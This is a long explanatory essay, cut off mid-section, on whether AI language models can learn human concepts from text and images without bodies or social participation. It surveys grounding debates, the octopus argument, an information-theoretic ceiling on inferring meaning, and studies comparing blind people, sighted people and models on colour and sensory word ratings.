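# Learning from human records without a body or a society: what AI systems can and cannot learn

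## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further on human judgments and on tasks. Many current systems are multimodal, meaning they also learn from images, sound or video. Most of this material comes from people, who learned what they know by living in bodies and among other people. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a system can learn from these records whatever their makers knew. Others think it inherits the limits of human thinking and also misses what people learn by sensing, acting and belonging to a society.

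Such a model can describe carrying a full bucket up a flight of stairs in July, probably better than most people would. It will mention the handle cutting into the fingers, the lean away from the load, the water slopping over the rim and the thirst at the top, although it has never lifted anything or needed a drink. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about hunger, a word that models handle "without ever knowing need".

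It is harder to say exactly what is missing. It could be a feeling, or a skill, since someone who has carried buckets can see that one is about to spill and shift their grip. It could also be a stake in the outcome: thirst makes a person stop and drink, and nothing comparable happens in the model. Experiments can only find differences that show up in behavior, and even those are hard to interpret. Kadambi and colleagues showed models a point-light display, a handful of dots placed like the joints of a human figure, and one model described a constellation. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, even the best model failed when the display was rotated 20 degrees, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of a lifetime of bodily experience. But UCLA Health also notes that newborns, who have had very little bodily experience,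 recognize these displays. Kadambi and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Gemini 2.0, although neither has a body. The failure may have had more to do with training data than with the lack of a body.

### What a model learns from people and what it learns from an environment

Training usually begins with prediction. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. For example, the network has to make "spilled" more likely than "sang" after "the bucket was so full that it", without anyone telling it what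 water is. Internal patterns that help with such predictions tend to stay. In a multimodal model, an encoder turns images or sound into strings of numbers that the language network can use.

The words at this stage come from people, and so do the choice of subjects and the mistakes. But a photograph of a bucket records light from a real bucket, and a table of tide heights records the level of the sea. Such records contain information about the world that nobody had to describe, although a person chose where to point the camera.

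The next stage of training uses human feedback. People write example answers for the model to imitate, and they pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. A second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers sometimes have another model judge the answers under written guidelines, but the standard still comes from people. An answer about buckets is therefore judged by whether raters like it, without anyone filling a bucket to check.

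In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, and something other than a person's opinion tests each attempt, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, or the rules of a game. Training makes the attempts that pass more likely. People still choose the problems and write the tests, and the model starts from skills it got by predicting human text. But whether an attempt passes depends on whether it works, even if no human has written that solution before or every textbook recommends a different one.

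So "trained only on human data" is partly true of the models of 2026. Most of their concepts come from human data, but they are also corrected by a source that does not depend on human opinion about the answer. Because that source is mostly software, a model can learn from it that a proof has a gap but cannot learn anything about the weight of water.

### Embodiment, grounding and social participation

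Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world and whose condition matters to the system. Kadambi and colleagues call the interaction with the outside world external embodiment. Internal embodiment is the continuous tracking and regulation of the system's own states, as when a human body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges. A system can have one kind without the other. An ordinary robot arm, for example, has external embodiment but little or no internal embodiment. A model that edits files on a computer acts and gets feedback, but it has neither kind.

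Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for outside the symbol system. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains grounding as many words getting their meaning from our experience with the world. This report uses a looser definition, which doesn't mention experience, to leave open whether a symbol can be grounded without feeling. For example, a thermometer's reading is dependably connected to temperature, though the thermometer presumably has no experience of warmth.

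Social participation means belonging to a group whose other members correct the member, rely on the member and hold the member to account, which is different from reading about a group. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026), an encyclopedia article on theories that give the body and its surroundings a part in thinking, cites developmental studies in which infants come to understand other people by looking at things and doing things together with an adult. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses a lawyer's distinction between a participant in a rule-governed order and an instrument within it. Users regularly correct chatbots, but that alone does not make a chatbot a participant.

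### Inherited limits and missing experience

Critics of language models often treat two separate claims as one. One is that models inherit human limits by adopting the boundaries and errors of the concepts in their data. The other is that models miss human experience, because some of what people learn through their bodies, actions and social lives is recorded only partly or not at all.

A learner can inherit human errors without missing human experience, or the reverse. A medical student in 1800 had a body, patients, teachers and colleagues, and still learned from them the serious error that bleeding was good for a fever. A program that learns chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, inherits no human opening theory, but it has never sat across from a nervous opponent with the clock running down.

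Keeping the claims separate matters in practice because they call for different remedies. A robot with a perfect human body, raised among people who believed in bloodletting, would probably come to believe in it too. A proof checker can expose a mistake that every textbook repeats, but it doesn't help a model understand thirst.

### Where the debate comes from

The worry is much older than language models. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) describes a paper from about 1948 in which Alan Turing imagined a machine with cameras and microphones. Turing wrote that even this machine "would still have no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. He thought that learning languages depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible, and recommended games and codebreaking instead. He was right that games suit a machine with little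 contact with the world. But learning language turned out to be far more feasible for such a machine than he expected, which is why the question has become pressing.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, rather than only to the people who read its output. He was criticizing classical AI, where programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shape. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad thought this difficult for someone who already had a language, and noted that codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts by using a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no first language, which is roughly the position of a purely symbolic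 program.

He also sketched a way out. Beneath the symbols a system would have analog copies of what reaches its senses, which let it tell one horse from another, and learned feature detectors, which let it tell horses from donkeys. The name "horse" attaches to the detector. From there, words can do a good deal of the work: a learner who can pick out horses, and can tell young from old, could get "foal" from a definition. Harnad suggested neural networks for learning the detectors. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, his argument applied only to symbolic AI, and he was hopeful about a solution. Language models fit his scheme awkwardly. They are neural networks, as he wanted, but a text-only model has none of the sensory input from which his networks were supposed to learn. (A later thought experiment, about an octopus listening in on a cable, revives the dictionary argument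 for such models.)

Brooks challenged classical AI by focusing on how robots act. Early robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, built a symbolic model of the room, used it to make a plan, and only then moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* reports that some of Shakey's tasks took days. Brooks's robot Allen had no stored description of the room. Its sensors drove three competing behaviors: avoiding obstacles, wandering, and heading for a target. Brooks distinguished two properties of such robots. They are situated, because they deal with the world as it is in the moment instead of with abstract descriptions, and they are embodied, because their actions immediately affect what they sense.

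Critics doubted how far this could go. People constantly think about things they cannot be in contact with, such as a unicorn, or what would happen if one sawed through a tree at a different angle. *Embodied Cognition* gives both examples as tasks that seem to need stored representations. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted the interest in complete agents in real environments but argued that operating systems and databases would serve as environments too. Its argument has held up well, given how much models now learn from running code. It also shows that having an environment is a weaker condition than having a body.

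In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) make the most direct claim about concepts themselves, which is that people understand most abstract things through more concrete ones. People say that prices rise and incomes fall because they see a pile get higher when they add to it. They also think of control as "up", because the winner of a fight tends to end on top and parents are taller than their infants. The chain from abstract to concrete must end at concepts that come directly from experience, such as up and down, in and out, eating and moving. Culture matters too, since people need to know what fashion is to think of ideas as going in and out of it.

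In a later interview, *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff drew the stronger conclusion that our bodies both make our thinking possible and limit it. If so, the two claims about language models are somewhat in tension, because a model that lacks a body also lacks one source of those limits. Lakoff and Johnson expected that beings with different shapes, such as spherical ones, would be unable to form some human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this speculative, because there are no spherical beings to test. Language models now offer an imperfect test, because they learned from the words of people who do have bodies. They use "prices rose" correctly and draw the right inferences from it. Either they have the concept without the bodily experience, or they have something that resembles it only as far as the usual tests can show.

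Functionalism conflicts with much of this. It is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material carries it out. Thinking is then a kind of information processing that brains perform and other things could perform too. Lakoff traces the position to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who later gave it up, and complains that it never rested on evidence. But evidence that bodies influence thought does not refute functionalism without further philosophical argument, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out.

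Whether a machine can learn human concepts from text depends partly on whether the body is part of those concepts or only a cause of them. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference with a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel is only something the car needs in order to run. If the body is only a cause of human concepts, like fuel, then some other cause might produce the same concepts in a machine. If it is part of them, like the motor, then no amount of text can give a machine those concepts.

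### The argument from embodiment

Put together, the case against learning from records runs as follows.

1. Human concepts depend on having a human body and on taking part in a human society.
2. Records such as text and images carry only part of what body and society contribute.
3. A model learns only from such records.
4. Therefore a model's concepts are bounded by human concepts, and are also thinner than them.

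Premise 1 has some experimental support. Reading the word "kick" produces activity in the brain areas that control kicking, and magnetic stimulation of such areas can affect how well people understand action words. The psychologists Mahon and Caramazza, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, reply that activity may spread from the concept to the movements people associate with it, without being part of the concept. This explains the brain activity well, but the stimulation result is harder to explain this way, because disturbing a side effect should not change comprehension. Still, these findings concern how human brains handle words like "kick". They do not show that every system must handle such words the same way, and they have much less bearing on words like "justice".

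Premise 2 is a matter of degree, and the argument works only if the missing part is large enough to matter. Lakoff and Johnson's evidence for the premise also weakens it, because they found the traces of bodily experience in ordinary sentences, which are what a language model learns from. Researchers can test the premise by comparing models with people on matters such as taste, weight and movement, and seeing where the gap remains as the training text grows.

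Premise 3 is false as written, for the reasons given above. A defensible version would be that a model gets most of its concepts from records, and tests correct the model only where something can check its answers. This revision weakens the conclusion most for mathematics and programming, and hardly at all for thirst.

The conclusion also contains two claims, and the premises support only the first. If the premises are true, a model's concepts will be thinner than human ones, at least where the missing part matters. They do not show that a model's concepts must stay within the limits of human ones. That would need a further premise, that a learner cannot get beyond its records by combining them, correcting one against another or extending a pattern it finds there. People regularly get beyond their records in these ways. For example, a reader may combine two papers whose authors had never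 heard of each other and see something that neither author knew.

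## How much of a speaker's meaning the words alone carry

A reader who combines two papers already knows what most of their words stand for, but a language model starts without that knowledge. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), uses a story about an octopus to make the best-known argument that text alone can never supply it.

### The octopus on the cable

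Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk without trouble. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send after similar-looking messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because old messages don't help. GPT-2, a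 language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they tried much the same question on it.

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" to mean the relation between a form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker wants to get across. They argue that if the training data contain only forms, they provide no information about what those forms relate to outside language, and more of the same data will not help. Their second example is a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing what a program does when it runs, and then has to state a program's output. They admit that this test is unfair, but that is their point, since the data lack the information needed to pass it.

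The claim is about what such systems can learn in principle, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes researchers who cite it as if it described a fault in particular models that better training could fix. It is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because Bender and Koller apply it only to systems that learn solely by predicting strings of text. They concede that a learner equipped to recognize the unit tests in public Java code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would have partial grounding. Most chatbots of 2026 learn from more than text prediction, so the argument does not strictly apply to them.

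The weakest point of Bender and Koller's argument is that it is hard to say what would count against it. A current model gives usable advice about fending off a bear with sticks, but defenders can put this down to the extra training, or to how often bears appear in the text. Similarly, Bender and Koller write that it would seem to contradict them if a system that had seen only separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on paired sentences. But they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

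### A ceiling on guessing what a speaker means

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) replaces the octopus thought experiment with something one can calculate. M is the meaning the speaker intends, and U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces. C is the context, which is everything apart from the current utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see, and what they said earlier. Cheng and Cotterell assume that speaker and listener share the context.

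They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit, four make two bits, and lopsided odds make less. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, for someone who has the words. It has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for a listener who has both the words and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds for someone who already has the words. Suppose a person says "it's cold", and four meanings are equally likely: they want the window shut, the heating on or the soup reheated, or they are just remarking on the weather. Someone who reads only the words in a transcript has two bits of uncertainty about the meaning. A listener in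 the room sees an open window and a full bowl of soup, and can't tell which of the two the speaker has in mind. The context has supplied one bit, and one bit of uncertainty remains.

A text-only system turns the utterance into a representation, and a decoder then guesses the meaning from that representation. Theorem 1 limits the probability p that the guess is right when there is a finite number |M| of possible meanings:

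p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The theorem follows from Fano's inequality, a standard tool of information theory. Suppose the decoder has guessed and someone reveals the true meaning in two steps. They first say whether the guess was right, which settles at most H₂(p) bits. If it was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, they then say which of the other |M| − 1 meanings is the true one, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. So H(M|U) is at most H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1), and rearranging this gives the theorem. The theorem holds however good the model is, because a representation computed from the words cannot contain more information about the meaning than the words do.

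If a speaker could mean any of five things, and 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain after the words are heard, then the probability p that a decoder picks the right meaning must satisfy H₂(p) + 2(1 − p) ≥ 1.5, where the factor 2 is log₂ 4. The left side is 0.893 + 0.620 = 1.513 at p = 0.69 and 0.881 + 0.600 = 1.481 at p = 0.70. It reaches 1.5 at about p = 0.694, so no decoder can be right more than about 69% of the time.

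A decoder is right 69% of the time only if one meaning has that probability and the other four share the rest equally. If the words instead leave one meaning with a probability of 1/2 and two others with 1/4 each, the uncertainty is still 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

Colors form a continuum, so Theorem 2 limits how often a guess falls within a distance ε of the intended color, rather than how often it matches exactly. Cheng and Cotterell choose as many reference colors as will fit with at least 2ε between any two, assign every color to the nearest one, and apply Fano's inequality to the problem of naming the right reference color. Their proof assumes that a guess within ε of the intended color always has the same nearest reference color, which is false near the border between two regions. If a speaker only meant colors close to the border, a decoder that always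 answered with the border color would be within ε every time, even if both regions were equally likely, and the formula would wrongly rule this out. A corrected version would have to account for neighboring regions, which would raise the limit. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Artificial languages, dropped pronouns and color chips

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorems on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each named one meaning. The other five worked like a cipher with the context as the key, so that symbol 11 meant 3 in context 2 and 6 in context 5. A cipher symbol and its context together revealed the meaning, but the symbol alone left all ten meanings equally likely. The six languages ranged from using only cipher symbols to using only plain ones. Small neural networks trained on 10,000 examples of symbols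 with their meanings were more accurate when the symbols were more informative, but their accuracy always stayed under the ceiling.

That ceiling can be well above what is achievable. In a language where speakers use plain symbols 60% of the time, the best possible strategy is right 64% of the time, but the theorem's ceiling is just over 80%. Results for a second family of languages, whose meanings were points in a square, also stayed within the bounds.

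Cheng and Cotterell ran a test on natural language using subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The dataset had 904,996 subtitles with a single pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. Cheng and Cotterell gave a sample of 50,000 to six models and trained a small network to identify the right pronoun, out of twelve, from each model's internal activity. Three of the models were text-only (Qwen-2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and three had also trained on images (Qwen-2.5 VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3). All six had between 2 and 14 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026.

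The estimated maximum score was about 94%. A crude rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and none of the models did much better. Training on images made little difference, which isn't surprising, since the models received the subtitle without the scene.

The last experiment used 38,975 rounds of a game in which two people see the same three color chips. One describes the target chip, for instance as "darkish red", and the other clicks on it. The network had to recover the color from the description alone. With each of the three color coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, the estimated ceiling for landing within 0.2 of the target was 70%, and all six models stayed below it. Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which the human listener chose correctly. The listeners also had an easier task, since they only had to pick one chip out of three.

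Both of these ceilings are estimates and may be too low. For Mandarin, Cheng and Cotterell seem to have counted only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for no pronoun. This would leave out any information in the rest of the sentence, which the models also read. For the colors, Cheng and Cotterell estimated the remaining uncertainty with a classifier built on the models' activity, and a poor classifier makes the words look less informative than they are. A better model could therefore exceed 94% or 70% without contradicting Theorem 1. The finding that I(M;C|U) can be large in ordinary talk is more certain than either estimate.

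### What the ceiling leaves open

The bound applies to people too. A native Mandarin speaker who reads one subtitle, without the scene or the preceding lines, has the same words to go on as the model. So the theorem is about missing context, not about lacking a body or a society.

The theorem also differs somewhat from the octopus thought experiment, because it allows any decoder, including one that has learned from the correct answers, as the networks in the experiments did, whereas the octopus never sees those answers. In an artificial language with only plain symbols, the ceiling is 100%, yet an eavesdropper who heard only the symbols could not tell which symbol went with which meaning. An earlier paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), comes closer to the octopus's situation by proving that for some context-dependent languages, even a perfect learner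 with unlimited text cannot work out whether two expressions denote the same thing. It does not settle how closely English resembles those languages.

Part of the context is itself made of words. If L is the earlier text and X is everything else in the context, the contribution of context divides again:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;L|U) + I(M;X|U,L)

A model that reads a whole conversation can also use what was said earlier. An earlier line about someone's garlic breath may be enough to settle who should have the chewing gum. Novelists describe much of the setting in the text because their readers cannot see it. Cheng and Cotterell leave the use of earlier text to later work, so we can infer little from their numbers about a model that has a long document to read.

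The bound also concerns what one speaker meant on one occasion, not what is true of the world. Even unlimited training text cannot raise the bound for a single ambiguous remark, but many ambiguous remarks about the same thing can still reveal facts about it. Someone who reads a thousand ships' logs can work out where the rocks are in a harbor without being sure what any one captain meant by "the usual place".

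### Whether a model's words refer

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. A model might fail to work out which coconut a speaker wants and still use "coconut" to refer to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this possibility with an example. Some ants crawling through sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student who has read one mistaken sentence about Peano and knows nothing else about him, sends the same words as a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it, but the ants have said nothing.

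Suppose Luke has never met Peano, and the one thing he believes about him fits Gödel better. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who can. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on such facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's input is more than bare form, because the words in it have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history.

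It is unclear whether a model belongs to the community, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen think that belonging might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them, and they leave open whether models have one. Even if models qualify, this kind of reference requires little knowledge. Luke refers to Peano but would still fail an exam on him. Likewise, a model could refer to bears and sticks and still be unable to help A.

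*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, requires more of the model itself. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire but has no function of doing so, so it can't be wrong about fire, whereas a state that training selected for tracking fires can be.

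They think language models can meet both conditions. For the first, they point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because of what others have said and written. A model likewise relies on what people have passed on. For the second, they appeal mainly to human feedback that rewards truthful answers, because whether an answer is true depends on how things are.

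They also argue that rich sensory data would not be enough for grounding. If implants recorded everything millions of people sense and do, a model could learn to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. It would link words to sights and movements far better than any text model, but it would still only be predicting recordings. It would therefore not be grounded in their sense, while a text-only model with the right kind of training could be.

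The appeal to human feedback is the weak part of the argument. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may select states that track the raters' beliefs, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

A reader of a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written by the paper's authors, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to respond to the world, and asked how language models differ. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds that inherited reference does not explain what kind of internal organization lets that reference guide a model's behavior. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection to things in the world is the kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

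Another reply to the octopus argument is that text preserves much of the world's structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) supports this, reporting that word representations in text-only models map onto image representations in vision models closely enough to retrieve visual concepts. Ratings of sensory concepts show in more detail how much structure text preserves. But matching structure does not settle what the words are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that mappings between two sets of things are easy to find, so something else must determine which one is right.

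Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the assumption that thinking requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and then proving that there are infinitely many primes. If such a being is possible, thought as such does not require senses. If the being could also read and write text, it could pick up words like "Obama" and "water" from other people and think about the things those words name.

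Chalmers concedes that such a being would not fully have the concept of red, or concepts of bodily action such as dancing, and arguably not our ordinary concept of space. It would mostly know structure, such as how colors relate to one another, but not what any of them looks like.

Chalmers's argument rests on the principle that what one can coherently conceive is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Many philosophers would want a stronger justification, and Chalmers himself calls his arguments far from conclusive. He also thinks it very likely that a human born with no senses would never develop the ability to think. Even if a pure thinker is possible, it does not follow that predicting text produces one, and Chalmers does not claim that it does. He argues only that lacking senses does not by itself rule out thought.

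Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take the opposite side. They say that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. In the first, the person consults and interprets texts. In the second, the person prompts a trained model and interprets its output. People also have an arrow directly from their situation to the world, representing experience, which the model's route lacks.

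The diagram shows the difference clearly but does not prove that it matters, because Floridi and colleagues assume that the arrow is missing. People can also know about uranium without direct experience of it. Floridi and colleagues could reply that every person has some direct experience to build on, while a text-only model has none, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference. The assumption is also less safe for models that run code, since they act on a digital environment. A related problem is that the analysis defines a hallucination as any claim that an ideally informed person could not have drawn from reliable existing content. Under this definition, a true result that a model found by running a new program could count as a hallucination.

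New names are also a problem for the idea that models only borrow meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A library's books refer to things because their authors did. But when a model writes a new function and names it, no person has used that name for that function, so there is no earlier reference to borrow. The rest of the program can call the function by that name before any person reads it, which counts against the view that the name means nothing until someone does.

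## What can be learned about sensation, movement and emotion from language

For color, people born blind are the closest real case to Chalmers's pure thinker, since nobody can touch or hear a color. The philosopher John Locke doubted that they could learn much about color. He supposed that a blind person told that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" meant their texture.

### What people born blind know about color

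Blind people can learn more about color from language than Locke thought. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that color belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Many also link colors with the usual adjectives, such as red with hot and blue with cold, as Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report in *Learning about color from language*.

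Blind people's knowledge of particular colors is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for color.

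Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but can infer little about its color. If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on color, because sighted participants labeled their color piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for the shape piles were long and varied.

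The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had the odd shape, 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla, while 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf. Occasionally the inference was more accurate than looking. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while 75% of sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

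The weak result on color has other possible explanations. People may talk less about the colors of animals, though Kim and colleagues know of no evidence for this. Locke's explanation also remains possible. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word "white" to a memory of the color, while a blind person has only the connection between the words.

Blind and sighted people also differ more in which colors they associate with objects than in how they explain those colors. About half of blind participants call bananas yellow, compared with nearly all sighted participants. But *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that both groups explain colors in similar ways. They agree, for example, that two stop signs, whose color serves their function, are more likely to match than two cars, whose color mostly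 doesn't.

Blind people are only a partial stand-in for a text-only model, because they have bodies and other senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted participants acted out concepts without speaking. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that nobody handles, but just as often for things people pick up, such as a banana, which they might mime peeling. Someone who has never seen red has still felt heat, so "red is hot" connects an unfamiliar thing to a familiar one, but a text-only model has experienced neither color nor heat.

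Blind people also learn about color in conversation. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues contrast them with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who learns every physical fact about color while shut in a black-and-white room. A blind person lives among sighted people, has to choose shirts that go with trousers, and can ask a friend for help.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, many colors would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other.

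A blind participant's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. GPT-4's answers correlated with an individual participant's at about 0.50, whether that person was blind or sighted. Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colors to the objects for which color was useful. But on how much the two objects in a pair differed, GPT-4 agreed with blind participants (0.60) and not reliably with sighted ones (0.23).

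Blind participants often reasoned from what an object's maker wanted. One said that fairy tale books are for children, and that colors grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals included the claim "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A text-only model has not seen any manuals, which is a reason not to rely much on such explanations.

The model's strengths were almost the reverse of the blind participants'. As Hauptman and colleagues note, GPT-4 readily identifies aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, arbitrary facts that blind people often don't know. It may have been trained on enough descriptions that it needs to infer less. Smaller models do worse, and some give green as the color of bananas, apparently because people mention a banana's color more often when it is unusual.

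### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a much wider range of experience than color, using two large collections of word ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses and through movements of each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, as in hunger. About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

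Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters. The one change was to ask how much "human beings" experience a thing by, say, smelling it, because the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything. The study therefore measures what the models have learned about human experience, and could not show whether they experience anything themselves.

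The researchers then tested each model on each dimension to see whether its ratings were as similar to a person's as another person's were. A model passed a dimension when they found no evidence that its ratings were less similar.

| Kind of dimension | Dimensions | Tests with four models | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 |

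GPT-4 earned all six of the sensory and motor passes. The real fall may be steeper than the table suggests, because passing should have been easier on the senses. A pass means only that the test found no shortfall, and small shortfalls were harder to detect on the sensory dimensions because Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people to compare with on each, compared with 22,730 on each Glasgow dimension.

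In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at how words relate to one another across several dimensions at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta much more similar to noodles than to roses because of how it looks and tastes. The researchers treated each word's ratings as a point in space, measured the distances between all pairs of words, and correlated the models' distances with each person's. In the Google models, the correlation was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor ratings than for non-sensorimotor ones. In the OpenAI models, it was about 0.2 lower for motor ratings but only about 0.02 lower for sensory ones.

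Emotion is one of the areas where language models succeed. GPT-4's ratings of the pleasantness of words had a correlation of 0.93 with the human average. On both pleasantness and excitement, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. This is partly because the test favors typical answers, which a model trained on the writing of millions of people tends to give, while any one person has quirks. But the result would be hard to explain if judging which words go with a feeling required the feeling itself.

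Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom describe movements, since few have any reason to write down what their fingers do when they open a jar. If so, better records could fill the gap. Concepts of action may also depend more on acting, which would be a more serious problem for any system that learns from records alone.

### Whether seeing pictures helped

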